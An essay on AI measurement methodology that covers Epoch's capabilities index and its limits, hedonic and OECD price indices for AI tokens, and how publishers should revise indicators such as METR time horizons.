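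The whole comparison depends on model B's scores. If B's true score on the old benchmark was 95% but it got 90% through bad luck, C and every later model linked through B should be about 0.7 higher in log odds. The example also assumes that a unit of log odds means the same amount of ability on both tests. Checking this takes at least two linking models of different ability, because with only one we can estimate how much harder the new test is but not how quickly scores on it rise with ability.

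### How the index works

The index has dozens of benchmarks and many linking models. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model's value on the index is a single number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope sets how fast that score changes as capability rises above or falls below the difficulty. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

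| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch originally chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each number and estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The Epoch AI staff page *Alexander Barry* dates the report on the change to 4 November 2026. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of the plausible values and a 90% interval. The method uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so an upward trend in the index can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

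The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no error bars by construction, and any error in the measured gap between the two models stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If that gap came out 5% too wide by chance, all growth rates in points would be about 5% too low, but their ratios would stay the same.

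### How a saturated benchmark drops out

The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%. On ARC-AGI the expected score is 99.4% for a model at 170 and 99.9% for one at 180, so the test can't separate them. With Epoch's formula for noise, the information a score gives about capability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so a score of 98% gives about a thirteenth as much as a score of 50% on the same test.

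Epoch can keep ARC-AGI scores in the data without choosing a date to retire the benchmark. The scores still help to rank older models, while newer models get their positions from tests that are harder or on which scores rise more gradually with ability. On WeirdML, the expected score would still rise from 88% to 94% as a model moves from 170 to 180 on the scale. The series stops being informative only if there are no tests on which new models score in the middle range. To guard against this, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

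Errors in a benchmark's questions can distort the fit. On MMLU, for example, they cap scores at about 93%. If the formula predicts 99% for a strong model, matching its actual score requires lowering the model's estimated capability or giving the benchmark a shallower slope. Rescaling the scores first avoids this.

### The Rosetta Stone tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested the original version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about one in five. The method had to estimate 253 numbers from these scores.

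Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in the hidden scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave 87%, so the shape of the curve matters little. These figures are high partly because knowing which benchmarks are hard already explains much of the variation. Within single benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the model explained 71% of the variation on average.

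They also dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times over, and refitted the model each time. Frontier capability grew by a median of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. (One of the paper's units equals about 24 points on the published index, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.) The trend therefore does not depend on a few benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks can't reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by developers training their models for benchmarks in general.

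To check the capability values, Ho and colleagues used them to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Some correlation was guaranteed because both quantities rise over time, but the combined scale predicted the horizons better than most of its component benchmarks did.

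In the paper's last test, Ho and colleagues measured how soon the method would detect a speedup in AI progress. They simulated ten years of data with 600 models and 30 benchmarks, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then looked for a date after which frontier capability grew much faster. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

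However, it raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence to support them. Real data are probably harder for the method to handle than the simulations, in which every model had a single ability and scores were missing at random.

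### Is one dimension enough?

The index gives each AI model one number, although a model can be excellent at code and poor at reading images. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their method predicted. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

One number works as well as it does because benchmark scores tend to rise together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

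Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation, to look for further dimensions. The first component has positive weights and accounts for about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced maths, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Only some of the scores existed, so the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are and strengthens the first component.

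In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks to study how the common factor changed over time. Among the 19 models that had taken all five of the benchmarks with the best coverage, one component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the part due to later models being better. For comparison, the common factor in human intelligence tests usually explains 40 to 60%.

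Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

| Release dates | Models | Share explained by one component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last drop to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and calls the result provisional because the samples are so small. With only four models, random numbers would on average give a first component of about 60%, so 64% is compatible with almost any underlying structure. Saturation may also explain some of the decline, because three of the four benchmarks were already easy for the best models by late 2024, and differences between scores near the ceiling are mostly noise.

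*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies factor analysis to a larger sample of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that have usually set the frontier.

A single number described models up to early 2024 very well. It probably describes newer ones somewhat less well, but nobody has enough data to say by how much. Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in maths and 155 overall is better at maths than its general level would suggest. But Epoch rescales each index to rise at the same pace as the general one, so the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at coding.

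The single number also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one test into two would roughly double its weight without adding any information. If Epoch added ten coding benchmarks, its measure of "general capability" would shift toward coding.

### Scores that are missing or chosen

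Missing scores do little harm when the data already show why they are missing. Nobody runs a 2023 model on a very hard maths test, but its scores on easier tests show that it would fail. Missing scores do harm when someone withholds them because they are bad.

Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks and publishes the best four scores. The model's true index value is 150, each benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and the scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best four will average about 57%, which gives the model an index value of almost 153. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier from September 2024, publishing only the best scores adds two and a half months of apparent progress.

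Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results. It limits the effect by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are flattering. This helps most with well-known models, since Epoch AI says in its announcement of the index that it tends to put frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. The paper's own rules also push scores up a little, because Ho and colleagues took the highest result when a model had several under different test settings.

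Developers can also train their models for particular tests. To look for this, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if a major lab had ever reported a score on it. They estimated every model's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. The optimized-for benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, or about three index points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

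That rules out a very large effect, but an effect worth a few months of progress is still possible. The test is weak because it covers only 19 benchmarks, and a lab can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between those models and closed ones.

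### Thin links and moving values

The scale is weakest where few models connect one generation of tests to the next. In the data behind a chart that Epoch AI published when the index was new, five models had scores on both GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Because the first test was too easy for them and the second too hard, their scores give little information about how much harder the second test is. The index has to link the two through other benchmarks of medium difficulty.

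The links between benchmarks are even thinner before 2023. Ho and colleagues left that period out of their main analysis because it had only about 100 scores. Including those scores lowered their growth estimate from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year and put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units, compared with about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many users felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the long series of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, but they also say that the early estimates are unreliable. Running old models with downloadable weights on benchmarks of medium difficulty would strengthen these links cheaply.

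Past values also change, because Epoch fits every model and benchmark together. New results change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the value of every model that took it, including models nobody has retested. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially likely to change. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any model had yet scored well on them. Models that later do well on such a benchmark get values that are too high until more results come in.

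Epoch AI's value for OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.3 in an early vintage of its data to 146.8 in a later one, and GPT-5's lead over o3 at the same "high" setting fell from 5.4 points to 3.2. OpenAI's o1 rose by about 2 points between vintages, while o1-mini hardly moved. Refitting explains only part of these changes, because Epoch also switched the GPT-5 setting it fixed at 150 from medium to high and may have added new scores for o3.

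One remedy is to freeze each benchmark's difficulty and slope once enough models have taken it, then estimate only the capabilities of new models. Epoch does something similar in its maths and software indices, taking the benchmark values from its general index and re-estimating only the models' capabilities. Freezing the values would keep past estimates stable, but it would also preserve any early mistake, such as an overestimated difficulty.

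### What a point on the scale means

Converting an index value into expected scores on known tests makes it concrete. Epoch's early data show the actual scores of models at different points on the scale. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
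| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Between 130 and 140 on the scale, scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 77%, but over the next ten points they rose only another 10 percentage points. Under the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor anywhere on the scale, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. On OTIS Mock AIME the actual odds rose about 44-fold over the first ten points and only 2-fold over the next, so the lack of room near 100% explains only part of the slowdown. Another part comes from comparing single models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the 7%, did badly on this test for its level, since GPT-4.1 nano, at 129.9, scored 29%.

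These conversions describe an average model at a given level, and individual models can be far from it. In the same data, o3-mini at its medium setting and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking both had an index value of 138.6, but they scored 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME. The 90% bands on Epoch's conversion chart show the uncertainty in the average score, so they do not cover this spread.

Small gaps between models are also unreliable. In Epoch's later data, Grok 4 was 0.7 points ahead of o3, but each model had a 90% interval about 5 points wide.

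Epoch says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. That figure is based on METR's first task suite. Version 1.1 of the suite spread the models' time horizons further apart, so a doubling there would correspond to about four points.

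## Measuring price trends when the products keep changing

AI companies charge business customers by the token, and they replace their models about as often as researchers replace benchmarks. A customer who switches to a model twice as capable at the same price gets more for the same money, although no listed price has changed. Measuring how far prices have fallen therefore requires comparing old and new products of different quality, a problem price statisticians faced with computers decades ago.

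### Matched models and hedonic indices

A matched-model index follows each product's own price from month to month and averages the changes. A new product joins the comparison only in its second month, so the index leaves out any improvement it brought when it arrived. A hedonic index uses the prices of new products too. It estimates how price varies with quality among the products on sale, then uses that to estimate how the price of a given quality has changed.

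*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates the difference with three AI models released four months apart, each twice as capable as the last. The prices in this table are invented. Each model starts at a slightly lower price than the one before, and its price then falls by 1% every four months.

| Month | Model A (capability 1) | Model B (capability 2) | Model C (capability 4) | Matched-model index | Lowest price per unit of capability |
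|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | – | – | 100 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $9.90 | $9.50 | – | 99 | $4.75 |
| 8 | $9.80 | $9.41 | $9.00 | 98 | $2.25 |
| 12 | $9.70 | $9.31 | $8.91 | 97 | $2.23 |

After a year the matched-model index has fallen 3%, but a unit of capability costs 78% less.

The last column assumes that a model with twice the capability is worth twice the price. A hedonic index estimates the value of capability from the prices themselves, with a regression:

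log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect

The gradient measures how much more a more capable model costs in the same month. The month effects trace the price at constant capability. Averaged over the models on sale, this becomes:

price change at constant quality = change in average log price − gradient × change in average capability

The choice of price index affects how spending converts into quantity. For the same AI market, Zhu estimates that prices fall 7% a year using a matched-model index and 40% using a hedonic index. If spending doubles in a year, customers get about 2.1 times as much AI under the first estimate and 3.3 times as much under the second. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index by matched models, with no hedonic adjustment.

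### Zhu's index for AI services

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, from February 2024 to August 2026. Most came from Internet Archive copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, which contain price data that the visible tables do not show. Each price is a blend of three parts input token price and one part output token price. These are list prices, so the index can't show whether customers' discounts grew or shrank.

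To measure quality, Zhu fitted a capability scale, similar to Epoch's, to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from before and after July 2024, including MMLU, GSM8K and METR's time horizons, anchor the scale, and Zhu placed the other 54 relative to them. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate, so the hedonic index leaves out most of the 3,208 models.

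Zhu ran the regression on a 13-month window, moved the window forward one month at a time, and kept only the change between the last two months of each window. The index adds up these changes. Because each window has its own gradient, the price of extra capability can change over time. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much in the first window and about 1.6 times as much in the last.

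From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell 7% a year on matched models and 40% a year on the hedonic index (95% interval 10% to 59%). These percentages are converted from annual falls in the natural log of price of 0.07 and 0.51 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), where a log fall of x is a percentage fall of 1 − e^(−x).

The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, so the whole hedonic decline comes from better models. The average model on sale in July 2026 was 1.46 standard deviations more capable than the average model 18 months earlier. That gain is worth 0.58 a year when valued at each window's gradient, which makes the hedonic price change 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

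The decline came in steps, when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half of it. In those two months and in May 2025, the month with the third-largest fall, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. Zhu attributes 43% of September's fall to one small, cheap model, GPT-5 nano. That is about an eighth of the decline over the whole period.

The index did not fall between January and July 2026, when its changes sum to +0.05 (−0.19 to +0.28). The 40% annual decline therefore averages a steep fall in 2025 and a flat stretch in 2026. Starting one month later, after the February step, would lower the log rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43.

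Zhu checked 40 prices by hand against their sources and found no errors. All 40 came from current web pages, so this check did not test the archived prices behind the main result. Zhu has published a random sample of 1,051 rows for others to inspect.

### Correct rankings are not enough

The hedonic rate depends on capability estimates that contain errors, and Zhu handled those errors in three ways. The method Zhu chose in advance, called plausible values, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range consistent with its benchmark scores and calculates the index for each draw. Because the method doesn't use prices when drawing capabilities, it adds noise that weakens the measured link between price and capability. The noise reduces the gradient to about 61% of its noise-free value, which also shrinks the estimated price fall.

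Regression calibration moves each uncertain estimate toward the average of the models that entered in the same month. The third option treats each model's point estimate as exact. Zhu does not know which of the three is right for these data.

Zhu then tested the ten anchors for signs that later models had seen the questions in training. Zhu checked whether models released in different years score differently on a benchmark despite having the same estimated capability. This test was possible for nine anchors and flagged six of them: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC science questions. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models. A more direct test, comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication, was impossible for seven anchors because they are older than nearly all the models.

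The table shows the annual log price fall with and without the six flagged anchors:

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Removing the six anchors barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998). But it reduced the annual fall by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 at the point estimate, more than halving it in both cases. Under plausible values the reduction was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

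Two capability scales can rank models identically and still give different rates of price decline. Suppose model A costs $1 and model B, one unit more capable, costs $2, so each unit of capability doubles the price. A month later, model C appears at $2. If one scale puts C two units above A, a model that good would have cost $4 the month before, so the price at constant quality has halved. If another scale puts C only 1.5 units above A, the earlier price would have been $2.83, and the fall is 29%. Stretching a whole scale evenly would not change the estimated fall, because the price increase per unit would shrink to match.

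In Zhu's data, removing six of the ten anchors hardly changed the average gain in capability (the point estimate rose from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations), but it cut the median gradient, which measures how much a standard deviation was worth, from 1.00 to 0.48. The premium for a more capable model shrank over the period with all ten anchors but grew without those six.

Lewis's objection that no AI measure has an interval scale matters in practice for any indicator that reports growth in points. Zhu's scale agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index at a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but this can't validate the price index, because a rank correlation ignores the distances between scores. A better check is to rebuild the scale from different sets of anchors and see whether the growth rate changes.

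The test does not establish that the lower rates are right, because the flags may be false alarms and removing the six benchmarks leaves only four of the original anchors to link older models to newer ones. The six estimates of the annual fall range from 29% to 59%, each with a wide interval, and all are well above the matched-model rate.

### The change of source in August 2026

Zhu took every price up to July 2026 from archived pages, and the August prices from live ones, mostly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. The index counts each model on each provider's channel as a separate listing. The code that identifies a listing includes its source, so a listing gets a new code when its source changes. Only nine listings appeared in both months, out of 295 in July and 242 in August.

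The hedonic index then dropped steeply in August, but this was a series break caused by the new source, which covered different models. Including August raises the annual log rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.73, which implies that the index fell by almost a third in that month. Zhu compared the 203 models that had a price in both August and the month before, under any code, and found that 72% had exactly the same price.

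The first version of the paper reported the 0.73. Before inspecting the August movement, Zhu had set a rule that kept the month in the main window, because models that were merely new to the data appeared to cause only 12% of the drop. That share was calculated by removing groups of listings and measuring how far the index moved, which makes little sense when nearly every listing has changed. Applied to all the new listings together, the same method attributed −102% of the movement to them. Zhu overrode the rule and ended the main window in July.

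Dropping a month after seeing its result usually deserves suspicion. Here, dropping August made the main finding smaller, the unchanged prices of the 203 models support the choice, and Zhu also reports the rate with August included. A parallel run would have measured the shift, but Zhu would have had to start it before the switch because live pages show only current prices.

### The OECD's index and the cheapest model at a fixed score

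The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes another quality-adjusted price index. It collects list prices from cloud providers' websites, averages them across providers, and measures quality with a weighted average of benchmark scores, according to its *AIKoD data*. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, reported that quality-adjusted prices fell 80% in two years across several kinds of model, or 0.88 a year in logs by Zhu's calculation. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* shows the index for language models alone falling by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.7 a year in logs.

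The OECD's method may understate the price of reasoning models. Providers bill for the hidden tokens that these models write, so the OECD multiplies the models' output price by a coefficient, which it defines as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens. For a model that writes four hidden tokens for each visible one, the coefficient is 0.2. The model's adjusted price would then be a fifth of its list price, but each visible token costs five times the list price. The OECD may have described the ratio upside down, but if its calculation matches the description, the index overstates the fall in prices since reasoning models appeared.

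Another method fixes a benchmark score and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. The cheapest model to match GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The price fell 27-fold a year between those two dates, although Epoch's line through all six points gives 40-fold. Across benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold using only data after January 2024.

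In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measures the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token, and finds that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and estimate that better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.

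| Measure | Period | Price fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Quality-adjusted index, language models (OECD) | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2-fold |
| Cheapest model above a fixed capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold |
| Cheapest way to answer a question at a fixed score (Roodman) | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
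| Cheapest model at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's hedonic index averages over every listing, including old models that few people still buy. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, weighting each by its share of tokens raised the estimated price fall from about 7-fold a year to 22-fold. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that customers moved toward models that were good value. The models with the best trade-off between price and performance also change quickly, and André and colleagues found that 30% of them lost that position every month.

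But Zhu's own measure of the cheapest capable model fell only about as fast as the hedonic index, so the starting point must matter too. Epoch begins each trend with a model that has just set a record, when that level of performance is at its most expensive. Zhu uses two performance thresholds, which 14 and 7 models respectively had already reached by January 2025, after competitors had begun to cut the price. Epoch's data also end just as Zhu's window begins.

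A single example can be far from the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of Roodman's examples, in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 a question to $0.0004 in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, six times Roodman's average rate.

### Price per token and price per task

A customer pays for finished work, and the number of tokens that work takes can change as fast as the price per token. If the price per token falls 40% while each task needs twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so AI may become more expensive to use even as tokens get cheaper.

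Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its per-token trends for this reason. For the other models, it checked six trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the full cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

Zhu tried to build a hedonic index of the price per completed task and could not tell whether the price had risen or fallen. All twelve intervals included zero, and the central estimates ran from a rise of 0.79 a year to a fall of 0.58. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that Roodman found to be the cheapest at some score, so they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold fall. Nobody can recover the earlier counts for withdrawn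 models, so a per-task index requires measuring token use every month from now on.

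## Revising published figures

The first version of Zhu's AI price index showed prices falling 52% a year, and the current version shows them falling 40%. Statistical agencies routinely revise published figures and handle each revision according to its cause.

Eurostat distinguishes three types of revision. A routine revision adds information that was not available earlier, such as late data from a member country. A major revision follows a change in concepts, definitions, classifications or weights, and Eurostat plans and announces it in advance. An unscheduled revision usually corrects an error.

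AI indicators go through routine, major and unscheduled revisions. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new benchmark scores arrive, and this routine revision is part of the reason the score of OpenAI's o3 rose by 2.5 points between vintages. METR made a major revision when it moved to a new task suite in January 2026, and an unscheduled one that March when it corrected a fitting mistake.

One release can mix different types of revision. Of the 53 tasks that METR edited in January, 26 got a new human time, a change that a statistical agency would make routinely as better data came in. METR released those changes together with the 73 new tasks, so readers can't tell from its table of old and new horizons how much of the difference came from the new human times.

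### A one-page policy

Eurostat applies its rules to all kinds of official statistics, and most of them carry over to an AI indicator:

| | Routine | Major | Unscheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New results or better human times | New task suite, survey question, formula or data source | A mistake in the data or the code |
| Notice | A fixed calendar | One month, with a rough estimate of the effect | None |
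| How far back | Every value that the new data affect | Every model the publisher can still test | Every value that contains the mistake |
| What to publish | An entry in the change log | Reasons, old and new values for each model, any series break | Cause, size, old and new values, and a direct message to people who republish the figures |

The notice period comes from Eurostat's *Guidelines on communication of major statistical revisions in the European Union*, signed in 2007, which recommend at least a quarter's notice for annual and quarterly statistics and a month's for monthly ones. A quarter is too long for a frontier time horizon that doubles every four months, because it would grow by about 70% while users waited, compared with about 20% over a month.

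Announcing a revision even a month ahead means withholding better numbers for that month. The International Monetary Fund warns in its 2017 manual on quarterly GDP that holding back known revisions damages trust and can make later revisions larger. A publisher can avoid this by releasing the new values as preliminary on the day of the announcement and switching the headline figures a month later. Users then also have both versions for that month.

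Publishers need a threshold for significant errors, because they can't treat a rounding slip like a wrong headline figure. Eurostat counts an error as significant if, among other things, it affects a headline indicator or highly market-sensitive data. It corrects significant errors without delay and all others within 30 working days. The threshold also determines how publicly Eurostat acts.

For time horizons, a reasonable threshold is a change of 10% in any frontier model's value or in the growth rate, or any change in which model ranks first. METR treats modelling choices that move horizons by less than 10% as minor, and at a doubling time of 131 days, 10% equals 18 days of progress. The horizons of six of the seven models in METR's January table changed by more than 10%.

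How far back to revise depends on cost. For major revisions, the IMF advises going back as far as possible and giving users at least five years of continuous data. Five years covers most of the history of any AI series, and retesting is expensive, so METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Correcting a mistake in the code is much cheaper because the publisher can rerun the analysis on saved results, so it has no good reason to correct only part of the series.

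At every release, the publisher should save the complete data file under the release date and never overwrite it. For an AI indicator, this file has a few dozen rows. For each revision, the change log should give the date, type, cause, models affected and effect on the headline figure. The IMF's template for release notes has a heading for changes in the next issue, where the publisher can easily give notice of a major revision.

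### Building a revision table

A revision table, or revision triangle, can have one column for each vintage and one row for each date measured. This one is laid out that way and holds part of the IMF's example, which uses invented growth rates in percent:

| Quarter measured | Published June 2010 | Published September 2010 | Published December 2010 | Published March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2010 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
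| Q2 2010 | – | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Q3 2010 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q4 2010 | – | – | – | 1.4 |

Each column shows the series as readers saw it on one date, and each row shows the successive estimates for one quarter, starting with the first. A revision is the later estimate minus the earlier one. The revisions from the first to the second estimate were +0.2, +0.4 and +0.1 points for the first three quarters.

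The mean revision is the average of these changes, here +0.23, and shows whether first estimates tend to be too low or too high. The mean absolute revision ignores the signs and measures the typical size of a revision. In the IMF's full example of 12 quarters, the mean revision is −0.04 and the mean absolute revision is 0.26, so first estimates have almost no bias but change by about a quarter of a point on average. After a year, the mean absolute revision grows to 0.42.

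Revisions to time horizons need a relative measure, because a five-minute change is large for GPT-4 and trivial for GPT-5. For levels, the IMF divides the revision by the later estimate. By that method, the revision to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, is −136%, and the revision to GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214, is +36%. The base-2 logarithm of the new estimate divided by the old one treats rises and falls symmetrically and expresses revisions in doublings, which gives −1.24 for GPT-4 and +0.63 for GPT-5.

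METR's January table has estimates under both task suites for seven models:

| Model | 95% interval of first estimate, minutes | Revised estimate, minutes | Revision, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.5–10.3 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 4.0–16.1 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–94 | 60 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44–144 | 101 | +0.23 |
| o3 | 48–165 | 121 | +0.36 |
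| GPT-5 | 68–281 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110–1,268 | 320 | +0.15 |

The revisions sum to about −0.39 doublings, for a mean of −0.06. Their absolute values sum to 3.34, for a mean of 0.48 doublings, which is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, or about two months of progress at the new doubling time.

Six of the seven revised values lie inside the first estimate's interval. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside, with a new value of 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. METR kept 102 of the original tasks unchanged, so the revised values should have stayed well inside the old intervals. One miss in seven would be unremarkable if METR had replaced every task.

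The mean revision near zero is misleading here because the revisions steepened the trend. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, by an average of 0.93 doublings, while those for all five models from 2025 rose, by an average of 0.30. This widened the gap between the two groups, released roughly two years apart, by 1.2 doublings. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, a 23% higher growth rate.

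If readers mainly quote the growth rate, the publisher should list revisions to that rate separately. When the method changes, the publisher should also apply the new method to the old set of models before adding new ones, so that readers can tell revisions from the effect of new data.

### Can the first estimate predict the revision?

If first estimates make good use of the available information, nobody should be able to predict the revisions from them. The usual test is a regression:

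revision = a + b × first estimate + error

If b is clearly different from zero, the publisher could have improved its first estimates by applying the formula. Random error in the first estimates gives a negative b, because the highest values are partly high by chance and tend to come down when revised.

Across METR's seven models, each doubling of the first horizon estimate goes with about a quarter of a doubling more revision (b = +0.26, with both in base-2 logarithms). The standard error is 0.07, so t is 3.6, above the 2.6 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven points. The positive sign is evidence against random error and for a task suite that stretched the scale.

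The result depends almost entirely on GPT-4. Without its two versions, b is 0.03 and t is 0.2, because the other five revisions are all positive and have no visible relationship with the first estimate. The regression is in effect a line between two clusters, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

The seven revisions are not independent either. They all happened on one day because of one set of new tasks, and two of the models are versions of GPT-4. If the new tasks happened to be hard for weak models, both GPT-4 figures would fall, and counting them as two pieces of evidence makes the test look stronger than it is.

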